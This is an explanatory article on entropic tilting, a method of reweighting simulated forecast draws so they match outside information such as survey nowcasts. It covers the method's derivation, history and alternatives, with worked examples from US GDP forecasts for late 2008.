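# Entropic tilting: adjusting a forecast distribution to match outside information

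## What is entropic tilting, and what is it for?

Entropic tilting is a statistical method for adjusting a forecast expressed as a probability distribution so that it agrees with information from outside the model that produced it. The method changes the probabilities as little as possible while making a chosen feature, such as the average, equal a stated value. Economists use it for forecasts of growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and stock returns.

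The practical problem behind entropic tilting is timing. Statistical agencies publish a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) only after the quarter has ended, so a forecaster who runs a quarterly model in mid-November has GDP figures only through September. Such models do reasonably well for the next year or two, but Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014) point out in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts* that the models do less well for the current quarter because they leave out more recent news, such as the October employment report or the latest survey of manufacturers. Professional forecasters read that news, and some economists build small specialised models to process it. Their forecast of the current quarter, made before the official figure appears, is called a nowcast.

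In the last quarter of 2008, the median respondent to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly poll, expected GDP to shrink at an annual rate of 2.94 percent. The quarterly model of Krueger and colleagues was slower to reflect the recession, and its average forecast for GDP growth was much higher. GDP shrank at a rate of 6.55 percent, so the survey forecast was too high but closer than the model's.

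A forecaster would like to use both the nowcast and the model's forecast, but they differ in form. The nowcast is a single number, perhaps with a variance that the forecaster estimates from past survey errors. The model's forecast is a probability distribution over several variables and several quarters.

### Forecasts as collections of draws

A forecast distribution shows how likely each possible outcome is. The best-known public example is the fan chart for inflation, which the Bank of England has published since February 1996. According to the Bank's *The Inflation Report projections*, readers of the older charts often thought the shaded band around the central forecast marked upper and lower limits, when it was meant to show probabilities.

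Krueger and colleagues use a Bayesian vector autoregression, or BVAR. A vector autoregression is a set of equations, one for each variable, in which every variable depends on past values of all of them. Theirs has four variables (GDP growth, inflation, the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate) and uses the last four quarters of each. That makes 17 coefficients per equation and 68 in total, which is a lot to estimate from quarterly data that begin in 1955. The Bayesian approach helps by starting from prior beliefs about which coefficients are plausible and using the data to revise those beliefs. The model also has stochastic volatility, which means the size of the random shocks can change over time, so the forecast distribution can be wider in a crisis than in a calm decade.

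No simple formula describes the forecast distribution of a model like this, so forecasters simulate it. A computer picks one plausible set of coefficients and volatilities, draws random shocks for the coming quarters, and runs the equations forward. The result is one possible future, called a draw. With four variables and five quarters, each draw is a table of 20 numbers. Krueger and colleagues produced 5,000 draws and gave each the same weight. The estimated chance that unemployment rises above some level is the share of draws in which it does. These equally weighted draws form the baseline distribution, which is the model's forecast before outside information is added.

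### The idea of tilting

Tilting changes the weights on the model's draws without changing the draws themselves or re-estimating the model. If the nowcast for growth is lower than the model's average, tilting gives more weight to draws with low growth in the current quarter and less to draws with high growth, so that the weighted average equals the nowcast. Each draw is a complete path, so the forecasts for later quarters and for other variables can shift too. Many different sets of weights would produce the right average. Tilting selects the set closest to the original weights, and the draws with these new weights form the tilted distribution.

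The requirement on the average is an example of a constraint, which requires the expected value of some function of the outcomes to equal a target. Forecasters can write requirements on variances and quantiles in the same way.

"Closest" refers to relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, then averaging these logarithms using the new probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and positive otherwise. Suppose a model has produced five draws for growth, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent, each with a weight of 20 percent. Their mean is 2, and a trusted nowcast puts growth at 1. There are many ways to reweight the draws so that their mean is 1. Putting all the weight on the second draw gives a relative entropy of 1.61, and splitting it equally between the draws at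 0 and 2 gives 0.92. The tilted weights are about 46, 26, 15, 8 and 5 percent, with a relative entropy of 0.27, the lowest possible for a mean of 1. The method is attractive because it keeps all five draws, including the one at 4 percent. The nowcast was only an estimate of the average, so it was no reason to treat high growth as impossible.

### How to tell whether a forecast is good

A tilted distribution can be close to the baseline and still be inaccurate. Researchers assess accuracy by comparing forecasts with what later happened, and three measures recur in the literature on tilting.

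Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the accuracy of point forecasts, usually the mean of the forecast distribution, and lower values are better. Suppose a forecaster misses growth by 1 percentage point in one quarter and by 3 in the next. The squared errors are 1 and 9, their average is 5, and the RMSE is the square root of 5, about 2.24. This is higher than the average miss of 2 because squaring gives large misses more weight.

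The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) accounts for the width of the distribution, which RMSE ignores. It equals the average distance between the draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws picked at random. As with RMSE, lower is better. If a forecast gives equal chances to growth of 1 and 3 percent and growth turns out to be 4, the average distance to the outcome is 2, two random draws differ by 1 on average, and the score is 1.5. A forecast of 2 percent with certainty would score 2, the size of the miss. If growth had been exactly 2, the certain forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the spread-out one 0.5.

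The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome, and higher is better. Compare two bell-shaped forecasts of growth centred on 2 percent, a narrow one with a standard deviation of 1 and a wide one with a standard deviation of 2. If growth is 2 percent, the narrow forecast scores higher, with −0.92 against −1.61. If growth is 4 percent, the wide one scores higher, with −2.11 against −2.92. At 6 percent, the narrow forecast falls to −8.92 and the wide one only to −3.61. The log score penalizes a confident forecast that turns out badly wrong much more than the CRPS does, and the two scores can rank the same pair of forecasts differently.

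### Where the idea came from

The principle began in physics, before economists used it. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, derived a measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution and called it entropy. It is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and was stunned by it (Holmes, *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*). In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) turned the measure into a rule of inference, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with what is known. If nothing is known about a die, the rule gives each face a probability of one sixth. If the average roll is known to be 4.5, it gives higher numbers higher probabilities. Jaynes described the resulting estimate as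 "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and showed that the usual computational rules of statistical mechanics follow from this principle.

He also held that such estimates are the best that the available information allows, whether or not experiments confirm them. This should reassure a forecaster only to a limited extent, because the argument concerns how to use information, and using a bad nowcast correctly does not make the nowcast any better.

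Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, show that Jaynes's maximum entropy rule is the special case of tilting in which the baseline forecast is flat, giving every outcome equal density. They consider this a serious limitation because flatness depends on the scale of measurement. A distribution that is flat for an interest rate is not flat for the logarithm of that rate. Using a forecasting model's own distribution as the baseline avoids this problem.

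The general theory for an arbitrary baseline came from statistics. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, credits Kullback with showing how basic the problem of minimising relative entropy is, and then treats it as geometry. In this picture, the baseline is a point, the distributions that meet the constraints form a flat surface, and the tilted distribution is the point on that surface nearest to the baseline. Relative entropy plays the part of squared distance, and under ordinary constraints on averages a version of Pythagoras's theorem holds. For any distribution that meets the constraints, its relative entropy from the baseline equals its relative entropy from the tilted distribution plus the tilted distribution's relative entropy from the baseline.

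With these tools Csiszar established conditions under which a nearest distribution exists, proved that there can be only one, and characterised its form. One convenient result is that forecasters can add constraints in steps. Tilting to one constraint, and then tilting the result to meet both that constraint and a second, gives the same distribution as imposing both at once. Csiszar also cautioned against relying too heavily on the geometric picture, since relative entropy is not a true distance. For instance, raising the probability of a recession from 50 to 80 percent gives a relative entropy of 0.19, while lowering it from 80 to 50 gives 0.22.

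Stutzer (1996) took the step from theory to reweighting a sample of economic data in a finance paper, *A Simple Nonparametric Approach to Derivative Security Valuation*. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on the future price of something else, such as a share. To value one, economists use a risk-neutral distribution, which combines real probabilities with investors' attitude to risk. Under this distribution, every asset earns the safe rate of interest on average. Haley and Walker (2009) set out Stutzer's procedure step by step in *Alternative Tilts for Nonparametric Option Pricing*. Stutzer collected the share's past returns over periods as long as the option's remaining life and gave them equal weights. If those returns averaged 8 percent and the safe rate was 5 percent, he had to shift weight toward the lower returns until the average was 5 percent. He chose the new weights by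 minimising relative entropy. The option's value was the weighted average of its discounted payoffs. The procedure needs no data on option prices, though a known price can be added as a further constraint.

Haley and Walker also show that relative entropy is one of a larger family of measures that could be used for tilting. In their simulations, the best measure depended on circumstances such as the number of extreme returns in the sample. Relative entropy is therefore preferred more for its logic and convenience than because anyone has proved that it always gives the most accurate answer.

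A year after Stutzer's paper, *An Information-Theoretic Alternative to Generalized Method of Moments Estimation* (Kitamura and Stutzer, 1997) applied the same principle to estimation. Economic theories often imply that certain averages should be zero, and the generalized method of moments picks the parameter values that bring the sample averages as near to zero as possible. It works well in large samples but poorly in some small ones. Kitamura and Stutzer instead reweight the data so that these averages are exactly zero, with as little relative entropy as possible, and they gave conditions under which their method matches the older one in large samples. Work on estimation in these years also supplied some of the vocabulary. *Information Theoretic Approaches to Inference in Moment Condition Models*, by Imbens, Spady and Johnson, has one auxiliary "tilting" parameter for each zero-average condition.

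Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002), in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, brought the method into macroeconomic forecasting. Robertson and Tallman worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which routinely used a BVAR, and they described a frustrating problem in their work there. Policymakers want forecasts that make theoretical sense, but models that forecast well usually contain little economic theory, and adding the theory often worsens their fit to the data. Whiteman and a co-author had already worked on pricing soybean options by tilting the forecasts of a model that accounted for the weather. In the 2002 paper, the three applied Stutzer's procedure to simulated draws from a forecasting model instead of past returns, using 10,000 draws in each application.

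With that substitution, the method works on draws from almost any model that a computer can simulate, and a forecaster can try different restrictions without refitting the model. The working paper tilted forecasts toward prices in the futures market for the federal funds rate (the US central bank's policy rate), toward a rule linking that rate to inflation and output, and toward a theory of consumption and asset returns. The results for accuracy were mixed. The published version, Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2005), *Forecasting using relative entropy*, appeared in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* with a single example from monetary policy.

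Other forecasters had taken up the idea before the article appeared. In *Bayesian Fan Charts for U.K. Inflation*, Cogley, Morozov and Sargent (2003) thanked Tallman for discussions of relative entropy. They used the method to add outside information to a BVAR's forecast distribution for British inflation, and compared the result with the Bank of England's fan charts. But Krueger and colleagues observe that the early macroeconomic studies mostly used point forecasts as targets and judged the results by the accuracy of point forecasts.

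## How are the new weights found?

Tilting is a minimisation problem with constraints. Suppose a model has produced N draws, y₁ to y_N, and draw i has the baseline weight pᵢ, which is 1/N if the draws are equally weighted. The forecaster chooses a function g of the outcomes and a target t for its average. To change the mean of current-quarter growth, for example, g(yᵢ) is just the growth rate that draw i has for the current quarter. The tilted weights wᵢ are the ones that minimise the relative entropy

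Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ / pᵢ)

while meeting two requirements:

Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ wᵢ g(yᵢ) = t.

With 5,000 draws there are 5,000 unknown weights, but the solution always has the same mathematical form, which leaves only one unknown number for each constraint.

### The form of the weights

The standard tool for such problems is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It attaches a number, called a multiplier, to each requirement and subtracts from the objective that number times the amount by which the weights miss the requirement. Using γ for the constraint on g and λ for the requirement that the weights sum to one, the expression becomes

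Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ / pᵢ) − γ(Σ wᵢ g(yᵢ) − t) − λ(Σ wᵢ − 1).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero:

log(wᵢ / pᵢ) + 1 − γ g(yᵢ) − λ = 0.

So the logarithm of the ratio of new to old weight is a constant plus γ times g(yᵢ). Taking exponentials, and choosing λ so that the weights sum to one, gives

wᵢ = pᵢ exp(γ g(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(γ g(yⱼ)).

The second derivative with respect to each weight is 1/wᵢ, which is positive, so the solution is a minimum. The exponential function is always positive, so every draw keeps some weight even without a constraint that the weights be positive.

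The multiplier γ is the tilting parameter. If it is zero, the weights do not change. If it is positive, draws with high values of g gain weight, and if it is negative, they lose weight. When Krueger and colleagues tilted their model's forecast for the end of 2008 toward the survey's −2.94 percent, the tilting parameter was −0.39. A draw with growth one percentage point lower than another therefore received exp(0.39) ≈ 1.5 times as much weight, and a draw five points lower received about seven times as much. With several constraints, each has its own tilting parameter, and the exponent is the sum γ₁g₁(yᵢ) + γ₂g₂(yᵢ) + ….

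### Finding the tilting parameter

The remaining task is to find the γ that makes the weighted average of g equal the target. Robertson and colleagues do this by minimising

M(γ) = Σ pᵢ exp(γ(g(yᵢ) − t)).

The slope of this function is Σ pᵢ (g(yᵢ) − t) exp(γ(g(yᵢ) − t)), which is zero exactly when the tilted average of g equals t. The function is a sum of exponentials that are each convex in γ (they curve upward), so it is convex too. It therefore has only one minimum, and a computer cannot get stuck at a false one, provided that the target lies inside the range of the draws.

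Newton's method finds the bottom quickly. Tallman and West show that as γ rises, the tilted average of g rises at a rate equal to the tilted variance of g. If the average is too low by some amount, dividing that amount by the variance gives a good estimate of how much to add to γ. The whole procedure for one constraint is as follows:

1. Simulate the draws from the model and calculate g(yᵢ) for each.
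2. Start with γ = 0, so that the weights are the baseline weights.
3. Calculate the weighted mean and the weighted variance of g.
4. Add (target − mean) / variance to γ, and recalculate the weights from the exponential formula.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the mean is as close to the target as desired.
6. Use the final weights to calculate whatever is of interest. The forecast for unemployment next year, for instance, is Σ wᵢ uᵢ, where uᵢ is unemployment next year in draw i.
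7. If later work needs equally weighted draws, pick draws at random with replacement, giving draw i the probability wᵢ each time.

With several constraints, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces the variance in step 4. Newton's method can overshoot in difficult cases, so forecasters often use a general-purpose optimiser instead. Krueger and colleagues solved problems with one, two, four and eight tilting parameters using the BFGS algorithm, a relative of Newton's method that builds up an estimate of the curvature. When the search failed to converge, they added a very small penalty on the size of the parameters.

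For some baselines the answer is exact, so no search is needed. One example is the Poisson distribution, a common model for counts. Tallman and West show that if the baseline is Poisson with mean μ, the tilted distribution is also Poisson, with mean t, and the tilting parameter is log(t/μ).

### An example by hand

The earlier five draws, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent growth, have a baseline mean of 2 and a baseline variance of 2. If the target mean is now 2.5, the first Newton step sets γ to (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25. The exponentials of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 1, 1.284, 1.649, 2.117 and 2.718, and they sum to 8.768. Dividing each by this sum gives weights under which the draws have a mean of 2.487 and a variance of 1.847.

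The mean of 2.487 is slightly too low, so the next step adds (2.5 − 2.487)/1.847, or about 0.007, to γ, bringing it to 0.257. The weights are now about 0.112, 0.145, 0.187, 0.242 and 0.313, and their mean is 2.5 to three decimal places. Each weight is exp(0.257), or about 1.29, times the one before it. The relative entropy is about 0.063.

The function M can be used to check this. It equals 1 at γ = 0, falls to a minimum of 0.939 at γ = 0.257 and rises to 0.988 at γ = 0.5. In general, the logarithm of M's minimum is the negative of the relative entropy. Here the logarithm is −0.063, so the relative entropy is 0.063.

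Tallman and West also relate relative entropy to ordinary probabilities. Suppose that outcomes come from the tilted distribution, but an observer initially thinks the tilted and baseline distributions are equally likely to be right. Relative entropy is the average amount by which one outcome raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the tilted distribution. A rise of 0.063 increases the observer's probability that the tilted distribution is right from 50 percent to about 52 percent. A single quarter's growth figure would therefore provide very little evidence about which distribution is right, so moving the mean by half a point is a mild change to this forecast.

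Tallman and West also show that the tilting parameter is the rate at which relative entropy rises as the target moves away from the baseline. In this example, raising the target from 2.5 to 2.51 would add about 0.0026 to the relative entropy. They remark that this relation is useful in practice but does not seem to be widely known. A large tilting parameter means that moving the target further would sharply increase the relative entropy.

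Resampling is convenient but adds noise. If the forecaster picks 1,000 draws with the weights above, the value 4 will appear about 313 times and the value 0 about 112 times. The average of the picks will typically miss 2.5 by about 0.04, while the weighted average equals 2.5 exactly. Averages and probabilities are therefore better calculated from the weights, with resampling used only for software that cannot use weights.

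Five draws are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real application needs many more, because the draws represent the model's full forecast distribution. Statisticians call this use of reweighted draws importance sampling. In *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions*, Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved that, for outcomes within fixed bounds, no other estimate from the same draws has a better worst-case error as the number of draws grows. In their simulations with ten variables, the error fell steadily as the number of draws rose from 100 to 100,000. Their theorem assumes the tilting parameter is known, but a forecaster has to work it out from the same draws.

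### Why no other weights are closer

The calculus above finds the solution but gives little sense of why it is the best. Tallman and West prefer a different proof, which rests on the Pythagorean relation from Csiszar's geometry. Let q be any set of weights that meets the constraint. Its relative entropy from the baseline splits into two parts:

Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / wᵢ) + Σ qᵢ log(wᵢ / pᵢ).

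This is true for any weights, since the wᵢ cancel. The first term on the right is the relative entropy of q from the tilted distribution. The second term is the average of log(wᵢ / pᵢ) under q. By the exponential formula, log(wᵢ / pᵢ) equals γ g(yᵢ) − c, where c is the same for every draw. Since q meets the constraint, the average of g under q is t, and the second term equals γt − c. The average of g under the tilted weights is also t, so averaging log(wᵢ / pᵢ) under those weights gives γt − c too. That average is the relative entropy of the tilted distribution from the baseline, so the second term equals this relative entropy for every q that meets the constraint.

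The first term is positive unless q is the tilted distribution, because log x is less than x − 1 for every positive x other than 1. So every other q is further from the baseline than the tilted distribution is, and the difference is exactly q's divergence from the tilted distribution.

For example, splitting the weight equally between the draws at 2 and 3 percent also gives a mean of 2.5. The relative entropy of these weights from the baseline is 0.916. Of this, 0.853 is their divergence from the tilted weights, and the remaining 0.063 is the minimum for any weights with a mean of 2.5. The proof also applies to continuous distributions, with integrals in place of sums.

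### Why minimise relative entropy?

One reason to use relative entropy as the measure of closeness comes from counting. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, gives the example of five dice that add up to 19. The combination 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 can occur in 120 different orders, but 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 can occur in only five, so the first is 24 times as likely. This imbalance grows exponentially with the number of dice. When the outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, relative entropy determines which combinations are most likely.

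In the five-draw example, if someone took thousands of independent draws from the baseline and they happened to average 2.5, the shares of 0s, 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s would almost certainly be close to the tilted weights. The equal split between 2 and 3 would be rarer by a factor that grows roughly like exp(0.853n), where n is the number of draws. This argument fits forecasting only loosely, because a nowcast of 2.5 percent is an estimate for a single quarter rather than an average over many draws.

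Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, offered a justification that does not depend on repetition. Earlier defenders of the principle had mostly argued that entropy is the right measure of information. Shore and Johnson, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, thought this left open why anyone should maximise it. They instead asked what a reasonable method of revising probabilities should be like, and proposed four axioms:

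- **Uniqueness:** the method gives a single answer.
- **Invariance:** the answer does not depend on the choice of coordinates, such as an interest rate or its logarithm.
- **System independence:** if two systems are independent and the new information about each is independent too, handling them separately or together gives the same result.
- **Subset independence:** information about one group of outcomes, such as recessions, gives the same result whether the forecaster applies it within that group or to the whole distribution.

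All four axioms express the idea that two ways of solving the same problem should agree. Shore and Johnson set out to prove that minimising anything other than relative entropy breaks at least one of them, unless it leads to the same answer.

The published proof had a gap that matters for tilting, because a set of draws is a discrete distribution. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, Johnson and Shore (1983) acknowledged that the axioms do not imply the result when applied only to discrete distributions. They repaired the proof by adding an axiom that the distribution should stay the same if the new information already agrees with it. This axiom is hard to object to, since a forecaster whose model already has a mean of 2.5 should not change anything when told that the mean is 2.5.

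A more serious objection to minimising the sum of the squared weights instead is that it violates system independence, which requires that adjusting unrelated quantities separately or together give the same result. In the five-draw example, this method gives weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which look sensible. But suppose two unrelated quantities, such as growth in one country and rainfall in another, are each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and outside information puts both means at 2.5. If the forecaster adjusts them separately and treats them as still independent, the chance that both are zero is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent. If the forecaster adjusts all 25 pairs together, that chance is zero, and the two quantities acquire a correlation of about −0.14 that nothing in the information supports. With relative entropy, the chance is about 1.3 percent either way, because the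 exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the weight on each pair is the product of the two separate weights.

This seems to count in favour of relative entropy. But Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, argue that Shore and Johnson's axiom, as worded, does not rule out such correlations. They draw on a theorem by Jos Uffink, who had questioned the consistency argument in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997). According to this theorem, when the baseline is uniform, the axioms allow a forecaster to maximise

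(Σ wᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. Relative entropy is the limit as q approaches 1, and the method of squared weights is q = 2. Shore and Johnson's proof assumed that the joint distribution must be the product of the two separate ones. Jizba and Korbel point out that having no information about a link between two systems is different from knowing that there is none. To single out relative entropy, one needs a stronger axiom, strong system independence, which says that separate systems can be treated as independent.

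The stronger axiom can fail in physics. Jizba and Korbel describe a pair of quantum particles for which the usual method infers entanglement, a correlation specific to quantum systems, even though an unentangled state fits the same data. They find that setting q to 2 or more avoids the error. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) therefore compares choosing an entropy to choosing between parametric and non-parametric statistics, which depends on whether certain assumptions hold. Others have replied that applying the consistency requirement more fully does single out the usual entropy, so the theoretical dispute remains open.

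For forecasting, the stronger axiom seems reasonable. A model such as a BVAR already estimates the correlations among its variables from decades of data, and its draws reflect them. If the draws show no link between two variables and the outside information doesn't include one, a method that creates a link adds something the forecaster has no evidence for. This is a good reason to prefer relative entropy, but it doesn't prove that every alternative is inconsistent.

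### Swapping the distributions, and other measures

Since relative entropy is not symmetric, it also matters which distribution comes first. Tallman and West explain that the usual order treats the tilted distribution as the desired one and the baseline as an approximation to it. Swapping the two gives

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / wᵢ).

If the baseline weights are equal, minimising this is the same as maximising Σ log wᵢ, the sum of the logarithms of the weights. In *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues describe how two methods of assigning probabilities arise from this asymmetry. Robertson and colleagues note that, in estimation, the swap leads to a method called empirical likelihood. The name makes sense for real observations, because the product of the weights is the probability of obtaining exactly those data. It is less natural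 for simulated draws, which are not observed data.

The swapped measure replaces the exponential weights with

wᵢ = pᵢ / (1 + λ(g(yᵢ) − t)),

where λ again takes whatever value satisfies the constraint. The sum of log weights, which physicists call Burg entropy, falls without limit as any weight approaches zero. Korbel notes that it therefore penalises such weights heavily. Putting all the weight on one draw has a finite cost under ordinary relative entropy but an infinite cost under the swapped version.

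Other measures lead to other formulas. Mandal and colleagues show that Rényi divergence, a generalisation of relative entropy with an adjustable order α, gives weights proportional to

pᵢ (a + b g(yᵢ))^(1/(α−1)).

These weights approach the exponential weights as α approaches 1. At α = 2 they follow a straight line, as in the method of squared weights. As α falls to 0 they become the empirical likelihood weights. The table compares three members of this family in the five-draw example, for a target mean of 2.5 and a much more demanding target of 3.5.

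| Target mean | Measure | Weight on 0 | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 | on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Relative entropy | 11.2% | 14.5% | 18.7% | 24.2% | 31.3% |
| 2.5 | Swapped (empirical likelihood) | 12.1% | 14.4% | 17.7% | 23.0% | 32.8% |
| 2.5 | Squared weights | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| 3.5 | Relative entropy | 0.9% | 2.7% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 65.9% |
| 3.5 | Swapped (empirical likelihood) | 3.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 11.5% | 74.6% |
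| 3.5 | Squared weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 58.3% |

For the modest target, the three sets of weights are nearly the same. For the demanding one, they differ at the extremes. Empirical likelihood keeps more than three times as much weight on zero growth as relative entropy does, and offsets this by putting about three quarters of the weight on the highest draw. The method of squared weights gives no weight to growth of 0 or 1 percent, even though the outside information concerned only the average. Its weights have the largest possible effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. Relative entropy falls between the two. The choice of measure therefore matters most when the outside information is far from the model's forecast and the forecaster cares about the risk of an extreme outcome.

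## Which features of a forecast can be imposed, and how do they change its shape?

A draw's tilted weight depends on its outcome only through the function g, so the choice of g determines the shape of the tilted distribution. Tilting can impose any feature that a forecaster can write as an average. The simplest is mean growth. The probability of negative growth is also an average, because it is the mean of a function that equals 1 when growth is negative and 0 otherwise. Imposing a variance takes two constraints, one that fixes the mean at m and one that sets the average of (y − m)², which is then the variance.

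| Feature | Function g | Target | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | y | m | Rise or fall exponentially with the outcome |
| Mean and variance | y and (y − m)² | m and v | Bell-shaped to narrow the forecast, U-shaped to widen it |
| Probability of an outcome below c | 1 if y is below c, otherwise 0 | p | One constant below c and another above it |

The outcome y can combine several variables or quarters. Tallman and West give examples in which it is the sum of several quantities or the ratio of one to another. A forecaster could therefore impose a view about growth over a whole year on a model that produces quarterly draws.

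### Means and variances

The effect of a mean constraint is easiest to see when the baseline is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Its density is proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/2σ²). Multiplying this by the tilting factor exp(γy) and completing the square gives, apart from a constant,

exp(−(y − μ − γσ²)²/2σ²).

Tilting the mean of a normal forecast shifts the bell curve by γσ², where γ is the tilting parameter, and leaves its shape unchanged. Suppose a model's forecast for growth is normal with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1.56, which puts 10 percent of the probability below zero. Tilting the mean to 1 percent takes a γ of −1/1.56², or about −0.41, and the standard deviation stays at 1.56. Krueger and colleagues point out that, in the normal case, targeting the mean alone is the same as targeting the mean together with the model's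 own variance. This can be a drawback with a nowcast, which often deserves more confidence than the model's forecast, because a mean constraint moves the center of the forecast without narrowing its spread.

Other baselines do change width. A Poisson baseline stays Poisson, with a variance equal to its mean, so raising its mean from 4 to 9 also raises its variance from 4 to 9. In general, tilting a skewed distribution toward its longer tail widens it, at least at first, and tilting it away narrows it.

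Adding a variance constraint lets the forecaster set the width of the distribution. If the baseline is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the tilted forecast is also normal, with the requested mean m and variance v. The tilting parameters are (m − μ)/σ² on y and (1/σ² − 1/v)/2 on (y − m)². The second parameter is negative when v is smaller than σ², so draws far from m lose weight on both sides. The first parameter is the same as with a mean constraint alone, so comparing its values with and without the variance constraint gives a rough check on whether a real baseline is close to normal.

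### Growth at the end of 2008

Krueger and colleagues applied both kinds of constraint to a real model's forecasts for the last quarter of 2008. Their target for the mean was the US SPF's nowcast of −2.94 percent. For the variance, they averaged the squared errors of the survey's previous 20 nowcasts and got 2.41, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.55 percentage points.

With the mean constraint alone, the weight on a draw with growth y was proportional to

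exp(−0.39y).

With both constraints, it was proportional to

exp(−0.54y − 0.21(y + 2.94)²).

The first function rises steadily as growth falls. The second is bell-shaped and peaks at growth of about −4.2 percent. The peak is below the target of −2.94 because the model had produced many more draws above −2.94 than below it, and the weights had to offset this. The table shows how much weight each function gives to a draw, relative to a draw at −2.94.

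| Growth in the draw | Mean only | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| −2.94% | 1 | 1 |
| −4.2% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| −6.55% | 4.1 | 0.46 |
| −8% | 7.2 | 0.07 |

The mean constraint alone piled up a lot of probability at the lower end of the tilted distribution, among the deepest contractions the model had simulated, instead of producing a bell curve centred on −2.94. The distribution with both constraints was bell-shaped.

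The normal case suggests why. The tail of a normal distribution thins out faster than any exponential can grow, so tilting shifts the curve without changing its shape. If the tail is fatter, the rising weights can cancel much of the thinning, leaving extreme draws with a large share of the probability. The BVAR has stochastic volatility, which tends to fatten the tails. The tilting parameters also indicate that its forecast was not normal. Adding the variance constraint moved the parameter on y from −0.39 to −0.54, whereas with a normal baseline it would have stayed the same.

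The actual figure of −6.55 percent was 3.61 points below the nowcast, or about 2.3 of the survey's standard deviations. If the bell-shaped distribution was roughly normal, it gave growth that low only about a 1 percent chance. The mean-only version, despite its strange shape, put much more weight on draws near the actual outcome. The variance of 2.41 came from survey errors made mostly in the calmer years before the crisis, so it made the survey look more reliable than it was that quarter. But one extreme quarter is a poor basis for choosing between the two methods. Over their full sample from 1988 to 2013, Krueger and colleagues found that adding the variance made the forecast distributions slightly more accurate.

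### Probabilities and quantiles

Outside information often comes as a probability. Suppose the model with a mean of 2 percent gives negative growth a 10 percent chance, and a source the forecaster trusts more puts it at 25 percent. The function g now takes only two values, so there are only two multipliers, one for draws below zero and one for the rest. The draws below zero hold 10 percent of the weight and must end up with 25 percent, so their multiplier is 25/10, or 2.5. The multiplier for the rest is 75/90, or about 0.833. With 5,000 equally weighted draws, the weight of each of the 500 draws with negative growth rises from 0.02 percent to 0.05 percent, and the weight of each of the other 4,500 falls to about 0.0167 percent.

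Tallman and West proved that this works for any number of quantiles. The quantiles divide the range of outcomes into intervals, and each draw's new weight is

baseline weight × (target probability of its interval / baseline probability of its interval).

A formula gives the tilting parameters directly, so no search is needed. If an interval has baseline probability s₀ and target probability s, and the last interval has baseline probability r₀ and target probability r, then the tilting parameter for the former is log(s r₀ / (s₀ r)). In the example this is log 3, because each draw below zero ends up with three times the weight of each other draw.

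This makes the new density jump at zero, from 2.5 times the baseline density just below zero to 0.833 times the baseline density just above it. If the baseline is normal, the new density just below zero is about 0.28, higher than the 0.21 at the old peak of 2 percent. The forecast therefore has two peaks, and growth of −0.1 percent looks more likely than growth of 2 percent, which a forecaster who raised the chance of a contraction to 25 percent probably did not intend.

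The jump appears because the outside source gave only the chance of a contraction, not its depth. Tilting keeps the model's relative probabilities within each interval, so in the normal example the average growth rate in draws with negative growth is about −0.74 percent both before and after tilting. The overall mean falls from 2 to about 1.54 percent only because contractions are now more probable.

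Moving the whole bell curve down until a quarter of it is below zero would give a smooth alternative, with a mean of about 1.05. The relative entropy of that change is 0.184, twice the 0.092 of the version with the jump. Tilting produces the jump because it minimises relative entropy without regard to smoothness. A forecaster who believes that a higher risk of contraction comes with weaker growth in general has to supply that belief, for example by also constraining the mean. Krueger and colleagues suggest that using more constraints can make a tilted distribution smoother.

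Quantile constraints have an advantage when the baseline has very fat tails. Tallman and West note that a mean constraint has a solution only if the average of exp(γy) is finite for suitable values of γ, and this condition fails for some distributions that standard models of log-transformed data produce. A computer may still find weights for a finite set of draws, but those weights can depend heavily on the few largest draws. A quantile constraint can be met whenever the baseline gives some probability to every interval, because it depends only on which interval each draw falls in, however far out the draw lies.

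### Is a point forecast a mean or a median?

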